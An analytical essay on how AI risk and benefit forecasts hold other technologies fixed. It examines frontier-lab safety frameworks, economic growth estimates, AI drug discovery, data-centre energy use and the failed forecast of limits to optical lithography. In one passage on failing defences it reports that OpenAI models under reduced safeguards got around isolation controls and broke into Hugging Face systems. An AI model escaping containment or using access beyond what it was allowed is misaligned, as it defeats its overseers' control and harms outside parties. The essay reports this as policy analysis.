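OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out what the company will do before releasing a dangerous model, uses the tools available in 2021 as a fixed baseline. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical threats if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what unlimited access to those tools would provide. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts the harm that a model adds to "a baseline without generative AI".

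Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for these weapons. The threshold for known weapons has no baseline date. The other covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist they would otherwise have to recruit. There might be only hundreds of such specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world where the best AI models are from 2023.

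Measuring risk against a frozen date keeps companies from missing increases that build up over several releases. Suppose companies release five models in a row, each of which raises an attacker's chance of success by a fifth over the one before. If the chance starts at 1%, no single release adds more than about 0.4 percentage points, but together the five raise it to about 2.5%. A company that always compared its new model with the last one could approve all five. Comparing each model with the original 1% shows the whole increase.

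The drawback is that other technologies keep changing after the baseline date. If DNA synthesis has become cheaper since then, a hypothetical attacker with both the AI and the cheaper DNA succeeds 9% of the time, 8 points above the old baseline. Of those 8 points, AI alone would have caused 3.5, cheaper DNA alone would have caused 1, and the remaining 3.5 come from having both. A company that attributed all 8 points to its model would overstate the model's own contribution. If screening has spread instead, the attacker with the AI succeeds 1.1% of the time. The model then looks almost harmless because the rate is barely above the old 1%, even though withdrawing it would cut the remaining risk by more than three quarters.

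OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody can "currently" bring it about with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives tools available in 2021 as its example of existing tools. That example matched "currently" in 2021, but it becomes more outdated each year. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether "tools" means only search engines and software or laboratory equipment as well, so two teams could both follow the definition and give their comparison groups quite different resources.

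### Baselines that follow the competition

A frozen baseline helps these companies recognise a dangerous model. When they decide what to do about it, all three may also consider what rivals have released. Google gives the example that releasing its own model would probably add little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems add relatively little, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

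The rival baseline is narrower than the approach Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues took in 2024. They compared open models with everything else an attacker could use, including search engines and closed models, and then asked how defenders would respond. The rival baseline covers only other companies' AI, not DNA synthesis or laboratory automation.

The argument that a model adds no risk because similar models are available is also somewhat circular. If two companies release equally capable models on the same day, each can truthfully report that its own adds nothing, because the other is available. Yet by the table's numbers, the two releases together raise the risk from 1% to 4.5%. Anthropic made this kind of argument more important when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The earlier version committed the company to reducing the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level whatever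 other developers did. Anthropic now says it can't promise that alone, because if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

The companies have put some limits on the argument. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the industry's total. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both its board and its chief executive must approve the risk report. These rules make the comparison visible, but the argument is still circular.

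### Technologies the frameworks let move

Google's assumptions about future defences vary by threat. In its entry on cyberattacks, it reasons that automated defence and "social adaptation" could follow the theft of a dangerous model, so the most expensive protections against theft are probably not worth the harm to innovation. But for biological and similar weapons, it argues that defences against some threats are hard to build, so a stolen model could do great damage. It still recommends the same security level in both cases, because the people a model would most help to build such weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it.

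The judgement about cyberattacks depends more on a forecast than the other one does. If automated defence arrives late, Google's recommended security will have been too low, and a thief can use a stolen model immediately while companies are still adapting. Google's position would be stronger if it named the defences it expects and a date by which they should be in use. It could then raise the security level if they failed to appear.

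Some of the thresholds in OpenAI's framework depend on other technologies. A model reaches the "Critical" level for biology if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if people can connect it to equipment and have it complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. A model that falls short of the second condition today could therefore meet it later, without changing, if somebody builds a better automated laboratory. The framework covers new or updated deployments, such as a new model or a significant new feature, but OpenAI does not retest a model simply because time has passed. OpenAI does promise to watch for better ways of drawing out a model's abilities, and it treats any single test result as a lower bound on them.

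By contrast, a model that reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks may no longer qualify once defenders harden their systems further. One way to reach that level is to break into many "hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A test built from last year's software would miss the improved defenses and overstate the danger.

In 2026, GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model to reach this level. The company's release plan treated the balance between attack and defence as something it could shift. OpenAI would first give its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers, then widen access for defensive use through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last, whereas the 2025 framework describes the danger as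 upsetting the "current" balance. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework to better reflect future models and the environments they run in.

Anthropic recognises that AI could speed up other technologies but does not yet measure how much. One of its thresholds covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which it finds easier to assess and expects its models to be well suited to. It also says that faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. Evaluating only AI research is reasonable if that field speeds up first. But if a model turned out to be unusually good at designing weapons or robots, Anthropic's tests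 for this threshold would not detect it, and the company would understate the danger.

A July 2026 change to the same threshold shows the difference between an effect and a forecast. If AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI's help, but AI's help keeps it steady, then AI has doubled the pace, other things equal. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because whatever is slowing progress might continue to cancel AI's contribution. It looks for a pace at least twice as fast as both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. The company deliberately chose the observed or expected trend, with all factors changing, over AI's separate effect. That suits a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but not an estimate of how much AI contributes.

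### From test scores to losses

The frameworks sort AI models into levels and seldom quantify the harm. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on managing AI risk, and eleven other institutions tried to quantify it in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They built nine risk models for different kinds of cyberattack, using a method they describe in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each risk model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The input is an AI system's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The researchers hope regulators will use such risk models to set limits, as happened in nuclear power when engineers replaced verbal ratings of risk with numerical ones.

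A hypothetical example shows what the method holds fixed. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack ten times a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success, for an annual total of $50 million. If an AI system's benchmark score corresponds to a 20% increase in all four quantities, the increases multiply and the total rises to $104 million. With the same score, the total would be $52 million if defenders also adopted tools that halved the success rate, or $207 million if companies instead came to depend more on their networks, so that each success did twice the damage.

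A model that gives uplift as a function of benchmark performance is valid for the defences and targets its experts had in mind when they made their estimates. A forecaster who enters next year's expected score into this year's model is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that other technologies will stay the same. The direction of the error depends on whether defences or exposure changes more. Because these models break each attack into parts, an expert who expects better defences can lower the success rate without changing the other estimates, which isn't possible with a single rating of "high" or "low".

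### When everything speeds up

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, by contrast, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to do research could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They therefore consider the whole range of technologies that would follow, including new weapons, new means of seizing or keeping power, cheap access to space and great material abundance. They ask the reader to imagine the discoveries of the past hundred years squeezed into ten. At that speed, the Manhattan Project would have produced an atomic bomb in less than four months instead of about three years. To keep pace, diplomats would have had to conclude the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons little more than two years after the bombing of Hiroshima, instead of 23.

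MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment holds the speed of human thinking and human institutions fixed while everything else accelerates. They state this assumption openly, and they recommend preparing early because some problems would arrive before AI was good enough to help with them. If governments could use AI to negotiate and legislate much faster, the thought experiment would overstate the danger. It might also be too simple, because technologies would not all speed up equally, and a disease might arrive before the vaccine that prevents it.

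The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, forecasts less. It summarizes existing evidence, and its scenarios for 2030 are about AI itself, whose progress might slow, continue at its present pace or accelerate. It leaves open whether AI will help cyberattackers or defenders more. That caution suits a review of evidence, but a reader who combines its evidence about today's barriers with its fastest scenario for AI would be assuming that other technologies stay fixed, which the report itself does not assume.

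| Document | What changes | What stays fixed | Stated openly? | Effect of what it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's framework | AI models, safeguards, rivals' models | For known biological threats, the tools of 2021 | Yes, though "tools" is undefined | Overstates AI's share if other tools improve; hides it if screening does |
| Anthropic's policy | AI models, safeguards, rivals' models | For new weapons, the AI of 2023, with expertise as the main barrier | Partly | Understates the danger if AI speeds up weapons or robotics research first |
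| Google's framework | AI models, rivals' models, cyber defences | A world without generative AI; weak biological defences | Partly | Understates cyber danger if defences are late; overstates biological danger if they are early |
| *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | Benchmark scores | The link between a score and its harm | Implied by the method | Overstates losses if defences improve; understates them if exposure grows |
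| International AI Safety Report 2026 | The pace of AI progress | No separate scenarios for other technologies | Implied by its scope | Could go either way |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Many technologies at once | The speed of human institutions | Yes | Overstates the danger if institutions speed up |

### Counting only the defences that exist

It makes sense to leave future defences out of a threat model deliberately, just as an engineer deciding whether a dam is safe this winter doesn't count a spillway that the owners plan to build next year. Companies test a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards for the same reason. OpenAI uses a version that almost never refuses a request. Google first assesses the "inherent" risk of a model without safeguards, then the "residual" risk with them in place. Google's approach includes both steps of Marshall's method, which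 are to exclude a cause and then add it back.

The argument is strongest when the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose a company's model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage if nothing protects against it, which is an expected loss of $5 billion. Safeguards that would prevent the damage cost $1 billion, but someone proposes skipping them because an equally good public defence is on its way. If there is a 20% chance that the defence won't arrive in time, skipping the safeguards saves $1 billion but adds an expected loss of $1 billion. The company should therefore rely on the future defence only if it is more than 80% sure that the defence will arrive in time. If the possible loss were larger, the company would need to be more confident.

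Existing defences can also fail. Anthropic has used automatic filters since May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone to build a biological weapon. Its August 2026 risk report disclosed that the filters did not run on its contractors' chats for the first eleven months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report, Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and changed its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after finding it. The new rating was still no higher than "low". OpenAI acknowledges that during internal tests with reduced safeguards, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If existing protections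 can fail in these ways, a company has even less reason to rely on ones that nobody has built.

A company can more safely assume that defences will stay the same if it reviews that assumption often. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and few defences will change much in that time. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can correct a wrong assumption in the next report. If someone steals the model, or the company lets people download it, nobody can recall it. The assumption then has to hold for as long as the model is useful to an attacker, which could be years.

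The case for caution supports a decision, but it doesn't yield a probability. Cautious assumptions also compound. If an attack has four steps, and an analyst's best estimate for each is a 30% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 0.8% of the time. Doubling each chance to 60% raises that to 13%, sixteen times as much. The higher figure may be sensible for deciding how strong a safeguard should be, but it would badly mislead a minister who took it for a forecast. It would also be a mistake to compare it with a figure for another danger that assumes future defences, as Google does for cyberattacks.

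Holding everything fixed is not reliably cautious, because it leaves out the technologies that would help an attacker as well as those that would stop one. Brent and McKelvey (2025) make a related criticism in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They warn that safety assessments may create a false sense of security by counting on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people are supposed to learn only by doing. Assuming that any other barrier will stay in place carries the same risk. In the invented biological example, the fixed forecast puts the chance of success at 4.5%. A cautious forecaster would hold the screening of DNA orders at today's level but let laboratories automate, and would get 12%.

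A forecaster who wanted to be consistently cautious would have to decide whom each technology helps, and some help both attackers and defenders. Automated laboratories would help attackers, but they would also speed up the development of vaccines, which might need years of trials before they benefited anyone. The forecaster would count the help to attackers as soon as the laboratories could plausibly exist, and the help to defenders only once the vaccines existed.

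## How forecasts of AI's benefits treat other technologies

In a forecast of AI's benefits, caution means leaving out helpful technologies that nobody has built yet, because a finance minister who plans around growth that never comes has to borrow or cut spending. But the resulting forecast is a minimum rather than a best estimate, because most of AI's benefits depend on complements. An AI that designs drugs needs laboratories to make them and patients to test them on, and an AI that balances an electricity grid needs power lines.

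### Acemoglu's multiplication

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on the economy comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who first circulated it in 2024. The paper relies on Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting. Under this theorem, if firms find a cheaper way to do some of the economy's work, total productivity rises by that work's share of the economy multiplied by the percentage saving. For example, making a tenth of all work 20% cheaper raises productivity by 2%.

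In the 2024 version, AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, and firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy's work. Early trials of AI tools suggested a 27% saving in labour. Labour makes up a little over half of costs, so the total cost of those tasks would fall by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. Acemoglu then lowered this to about 0.53%, because the trials had covered tasks that are relatively easy for AI. Gross domestic product (GDP) would rise somewhat more, since firms would also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the GDP increase as 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years.

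Acemoglu's model has four ways for AI to raise productivity: it can take over more tasks, help workers with the tasks they keep, improve machines that already do a task, or create new tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply, organises its objections around these four. His estimate leaves out new tasks, about which he told MIT, "I don't think we know those yet". It also leaves out faster science, because he doubted that it would have large effects within ten years. If he is wrong to leave out either one, the estimate is too low.

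Other economists have changed the inputs and found much larger gains. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024 and calculated an extra 0.7 percentage points of productivity growth a year, roughly ten times his figure. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) draws on experiments in which consultants, data analysts and managers worked with AI models of different sizes. It projects that better models will raise output per worker on affected tasks by an average of 175% over the decade. Multiplying that by the 19.9% of tasks exposed to AI and by labour's 57% share of costs gives a productivity gain of about 20% over the decade.

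That calculation assumes that firms automate every exposed task, including those where automation would lose money. It also treats a 175% rise in output as a 175% saving, but a worker who produces 2.75 times as much cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64%. The last two rows of the table correct these problems one at a time.

| Version | Tasks affected | Labour saved on them | Labour's share of costs | Productivity gain over ten years |
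| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu, before his final reduction | 4.6% | 27% | about 54% | 0.7% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 19.9% | 175% | 57% | 20% |
| The same, with a 64% saving | 19.9% | 64% | 57% | 7% |
| The same, counting only profitable tasks | 4.6% | 64% | 57% | 1.7% |

The largest single correction comes from the share of tasks that firms find worth automating. This share depends on AI's abilities, the price of computing, and how much equipment a firm must replace. A forecaster who updates AI's abilities but leaves the share at 23% is holding computing prices and equipment needs fixed. Even the corrected figures are rough, because Hulten's theorem is only accurate for small changes.

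### Weak links

When savings are large, what matters is how well the rest of the economy keeps up. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that all have to be done. A car factory with unlimited engines and no extra wheels cannot make more cars. They call the scarce tasks "weak links", and measure how easily one task can make up for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If AI became infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

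(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, infinitely productive software would add only about 2% to GDP. Work that can be done remotely on a computer accounts for about a third of GDP, and making all of it infinitely productive would add 18% at the preferred σ of 0.3. This result is very sensitive to σ, since the same change would add 50% at 0.5 and more than triple GDP at 0.75.

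The formula also shows how much a forecast can underestimate gains by leaving out a complement. Suppose robots became infinitely good at the other half of human labour, which accounts for another third of GDP. Robots alone would add 18% to GDP, just as AI did, and adding the two gains gives 36%. But having both would raise GDP by 60%, because each removes a bottleneck that limits the other.

Jones and Tonetti tested a version of the fixed-technology assumption on the past. They asked how productivity in American private business would have grown if firms had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, while people and existing kinds of machine improved as they did. At least 87% of the growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, or 57% with σ at 0.1, so most of the growth came from using machines for more tasks. The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest, because Jones and Tonetti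 used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms automated, a measurement they call "heroic". By their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

Their forecast lets other technologies change. Automation speeds up research, which improves machines of all kinds, and the better machines take over more tasks. If machines keep improving as they have in private business, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth nears 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (An infinite income means that the model has broken down.) These futures differ mostly because of what they assume about technologies other than AI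 software, such as whether farm machinery and laboratory equipment can improve like computer chips.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) quotes a fastest-case growth forecast of 13% for 2040 but predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks beliefs about bottlenecks explain most of the gap between economists and AI researchers. Bottlenecks don't rule out very fast growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model of linked fields of invention in which growth still explodes if automation advances quickly enough. A bottleneck delays the gain until the slow task speeds up, and AI may make that happen sooner. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises Charles Jones's view that AI will keep improving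 very rapidly but add little to growth for at least a decade or two.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may bring the dangers forward even as they delay the benefits, because production needs every step to work while sabotage needs only one to fail. An AI that is superhuman only at software could do great harm by helping someone hack the financial system, long before it could double anyone's income. The argument applies less well to biological weapons, because making one also requires completing every step. Holding robots and laboratories at today's level would therefore understate both the benefits of AI and the biological danger, but would matter less for a forecast of hacking.

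### What happened with electric motors

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how long a complement can take to arrive. Power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and reached about half only around 1920. At first, owners often replaced the steam engine with one large motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Firms no longer had to stack machines around a central shaft, so they could build on one floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Manufacturing productivity rose quickly in the 1920s.

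David was explaining why computers had done so little for productivity by 1990. The same reasoning can be used to quantify both kinds of error. Suppose a new motor saves $10 million a year in an old factory and $50 million a year in a rebuilt one. Over ten years, a forecaster who holds the factory fixed predicts savings of $100 million, and one who assumes immediate rebuilding predicts $500 million. If the owner rebuilds after five years, the motor saves $300 million, and both forecasts are off by $200 million. If the owner rebuilds after eight years, it saves $180 million, and the forecast that ignored rebuilding is closer.

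How well the comparison fits AI depends on what a firm has to rebuild. Factory buildings last for decades, and few owners will knock one down early, but a software company can reorganise its work in months and can use AI to help. Hospitals and factories are closer to David's case than software companies are.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, assumes far more change in other technologies. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He predicts that it would produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. That progress would include reliable treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, the end of most cancers and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan.

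In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei argues that AI's benefits depend on more than intelligence. More pilots don't help an air force that is short of planes, and he lists five things that could limit AI in a similar way: the slow speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of chaotic systems, restrictions from people and their laws, and the laws of physics. These limits are close to what economists call weak links. But he expects AI to find ways around many of them, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with tests on cells.

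His main argument is that a few broad tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive most progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody turned it into an editing tool for another 25 years. He therefore thinks more talent could raise the rate of discovery tenfold. He doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because experiments take time and have to build on one another.

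Amodei's forecast holds only if laboratories can keep up with AI. The AI he describes can control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run, and it can pursue many discoveries in parallel because they don't depend on each other. Doing so takes proportionally more benches, animals and technicians, unless choosing experiments better makes most of the extra ones unnecessary. The history of CRISPR suggests that choosing well matters a great deal, but researchers still had to show that the method worked in living cells.

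Clinical trials matter even more. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Covid vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months, so he allows about one year per drug. Today the trials alone take a median of 8.3 years, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, and the work before them usually takes four to five. AI has already shortened that earlier stage. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that Insilico Medicine completed it in about 18 months for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs.

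| Case | Years before trials | Years in trials | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual | 4.5 | 8.3 | 12.8 |
| Design as fast as rentosertib's | 1.5 | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| Instant design | 0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Usual design, one-year trials | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Fast design and one-year trials | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Even an AI that designed a perfect molecule overnight would cut the time needed to develop a drug by only about a third if trials stayed as they are. Shorter trials would cut it by more than half, even without AI. A forecast that holds trials fixed will therefore be much too low if regulators and researchers speed them up. Amodei's forecast assumes faster trials, so it will be much too high if they don't happen.

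The Covid vaccines also had advantages that most drugs lack. The disease was spreading so fast that trials soon had enough infections to compare, and governments paid for large-scale production before the results came in. Amodei names manufacturing as a field that AI could improve, but leaves it out of the essay's five topics. He reasons that medicines, once developed, generally reach the people who need them. That assumption is reasonable for pills but less reliable for treatments such as CAR-T, in which technicians take immune cells out of each patient, reprogram them and put them back.

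### The record of AI-designed drugs

As of 18 November 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full approval in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Rentosertib is one of the furthest along. In a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. The first patient in its final-stage trial took the drug in September 2026, and the main results are due around October 2029. By then, rentosertib will have been in human trials for about eight years, which is close to the usual time. AI saved roughly three years before the trials began, but so far it has saved little or no time during them.

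Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, may be the first drug discovered with the help of AI to reach patients. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected date of the American regulator's decision. About 70% of patients taking the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% of those on a placebo. Yet its discoverer identified the compound in 2020, more than six years before the expected decision, which fits poorly with Amodei's claim that drugs with large effects move quickly. The discovering company's research chief also rejects the label "first AI-approved drug", because the work combined machine learning with physics simulations.

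AI-designed drugs have done well in Phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. *Redefining drug discovery* cites an analysis in which 21 of 24 passed, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65%. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, about 40% passed, which is no better than usual. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what each phase tests. AI is good at designing molecules with suitable properties, but that doesn't show whether acting on a particular protein will cure the disease. The sample is small, and *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports the objection that most AI programmes chose familiar biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

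The tracker also gives the American regulator's general figures: about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% pass Phase 2 and 25 to 30% pass Phase 3. At those rates, about 64 of every 1,000 drugs that enter Phase 1 would pass all three phases. Raising the Phase 1 rate to 21 in 24 would increase that to 79. Doubling the Phase 2 rate as well would increase it to 159, but that requires a better understanding of disease, which Amodei expects his new tools to provide.

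Some AI-discovered drugs have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a treatment for the nerve disease ALS that did not get beyond an early trial, and *AI in Drug Discovery* lists several more failures, including Recursion's REC-994, which had limited effect. Even well-funded companies can face delays. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a sister company of Google DeepMind, announced on 17 November that it had raised $5 billion, but its own drugs had not yet entered human trials. IntuitionLabs notes that the company had already moved its target for starting trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026.

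This evidence shows where faster drug design stops helping, but it doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, whose timeline begins only once there is an AI much more capable than the ones used to develop these drugs.

### Electricity and emissions

*Energy and AI* (2025), a report by the International Energy Agency, treats electricity as an input that might run short. It estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projects that they will use about 945 in 2030. Its scenarios for 2035 range from roughly 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours, depending on how quickly people adopt AI, how efficient the equipment becomes and whether power supplies keep up. The agency warns that strained grids could delay about a fifth of planned data centres. The report gives efficiency its own scenario, which is sensible because earlier forecasts of computers' electricity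 use often went wrong by neglecting it.

The IEA's estimate of AI's climate benefit instead holds AI fixed and assumes that its complements, such as sensors, data and trained staff, become available. If industry, transport and buildings widely adopted existing AI applications, the savings in 2035 would equal about 5% of energy-related emissions. The IEA says that nothing yet ensures such adoption and that the actual effect could be marginal. The 5% is thus too low if AI gets better at saving energy and too high if factories and utilities are slow to install it.

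Nicholas Stern, Mattia Romani and colleagues gave a larger estimate in *Green and intelligent* (2025): AI could cut emissions from power, food and road transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, more than they expected data centres to emit. They allowed much of the rest of the economy to change too. In their estimate, AI gets more electricity out of wind and solar farms and helps to make meat substitutes good and cheap enough for many more people to switch. Food accounts for most of the gap between the low and high figures, so the estimate depends heavily on what people will choose to eat.

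How much AI reduces emissions also depends on how clean the grid already is. In the invented example below, one AI system cuts wasted electricity in buildings by 100 terawatt-hours a year. Another recovers power that wind and solar farms would otherwise lose, equal to 5% of their output. Both let fossil-fuel plants run less.

| Grid | Wind and solar output (terawatt-hours) | Emissions avoided per terawatt-hour (million tonnes) | Saved by cutting waste (million tonnes) | Saved by recovering wind and solar power (million tonnes) |
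| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly coal | 500 | 0.7 | 70 | 17.5 |
| Half clean | 3,000 | 0.4 | 40 | 60 |
| Nearly all clean | 5,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 12.5 |

A forecaster who assumes the coal grid will not change overestimates how much the first system will save later. The same assumption leads the forecaster to underestimate the second system's savings while wind and solar power are spreading, and to overestimate them slightly once wind and solar have replaced almost all the coal. All the figures in the last column depend on power lines that can carry the recovered electricity to someone who needs it, because the second system saves nothing without them.

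## Past forecasts that left other technologies out

Most AI forecasts are about future years, so nobody can measure their errors yet, but older forecasts about other technologies can be checked. The five below cover the limits of chipmaking, the market for satellite phones, deaths from bombing, the exhaustion of the world's resources and the electricity used by computers. In most of them, holding other technologies fixed caused only part of the error.

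### The predicted end of optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits with light. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist, and project a pattern onto it through a template, the mask. Finer patterns make faster chips. Around 1980, experts thought that this method, optical lithography, was close to its limit, and that machines using X-rays or beams of electrons would replace it within the decade. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced their belief to a formula for the smallest feature that a machine can focus:

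resolution = *k* × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the lens can gather, and *k* depends on the lens, the resist and how well the factory controls the process. In 1977, experts took *k* to be 1.0 and the aperture to be 0.167. The machines of the time used light with a wavelength of 0.436 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), which gave features of 2.6 microns. Experts doubted that wavelengths below about 0.240 microns would be practical, so they put the limit at 0.240 / 0.167, or 1.44 microns. (Henderson calls this light the "i-line", a name that normally means light of 0.365 microns. The formula would then give 2.2 microns, and the forecast would have been even further off.)

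The formula comes from physics, but the values of *k* and the aperture described the equipment of 1977. Experts had a further reason to think the aperture could not grow, which was that a larger lens keeps the image sharp over a shorter distance:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / aperture²

Chipmakers wanted this depth to be at least three times the resolution, to leave a margin for error. If *k* is 1, the wavelength cancels out and the largest acceptable aperture is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.167. The leading machines, which focused light with mirrors, could not easily exceed 0.167 either, so there were two separate reasons to expect the same limit. But the required ratio of three depended on how well chipmakers could control focus at the time. As focus control improved, leading factories accepted a ratio of one, which allows an aperture of 0.5.

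Machines that used glass lenses instead of mirrors appeared in 1978, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon soon made lenses far larger than experts had thought possible. Better resists and tighter process control lowered *k* to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 or less in laboratories.

| Situation | *k* | Wavelength (microns) | Aperture | Smallest feature (microns) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
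| Forecast of 1977 | 1.0 | 0.240 | 0.167 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses | 1.0 | 0.240 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Chipmakers accept a shallower focus | 1.0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Better resists and control, in factories | 0.8 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Better resists and control, in laboratories | 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Water between lens and wafer | 0.27 | 0.193 | 1.35 | 0.038 |

By the early 1990s, the limit had fallen to about 0.2 microns, roughly a sixth of the forecast. The aperture accounts for a factor of three and *k* for a factor of two. Shorter wavelengths contributed nothing because the forecast had already allowed for them.

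Henderson argues that people who had spent years refining one design took the current lenses, resists and customers for granted, and mistook the performance these allowed for an absolute limit. The mistake is easy to miss because the assumption looks like a constant in an equation. The forecast could even have seemed right despite its wrong reasoning. Henderson adds that if X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, historians could have concluded that the wavelength of light had ended optical lithography, just as the experts had said.

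When Henderson wrote, experts had settled on 0.2 microns as the new limit, which implied that another technology would replace optical machines in the most advanced factories within three or four years. That forecast also failed. According to Nanowerk (2014), the industry believed in the late 1990s that light with a wavelength of 0.193 microns could not print features much smaller than 0.1 microns.

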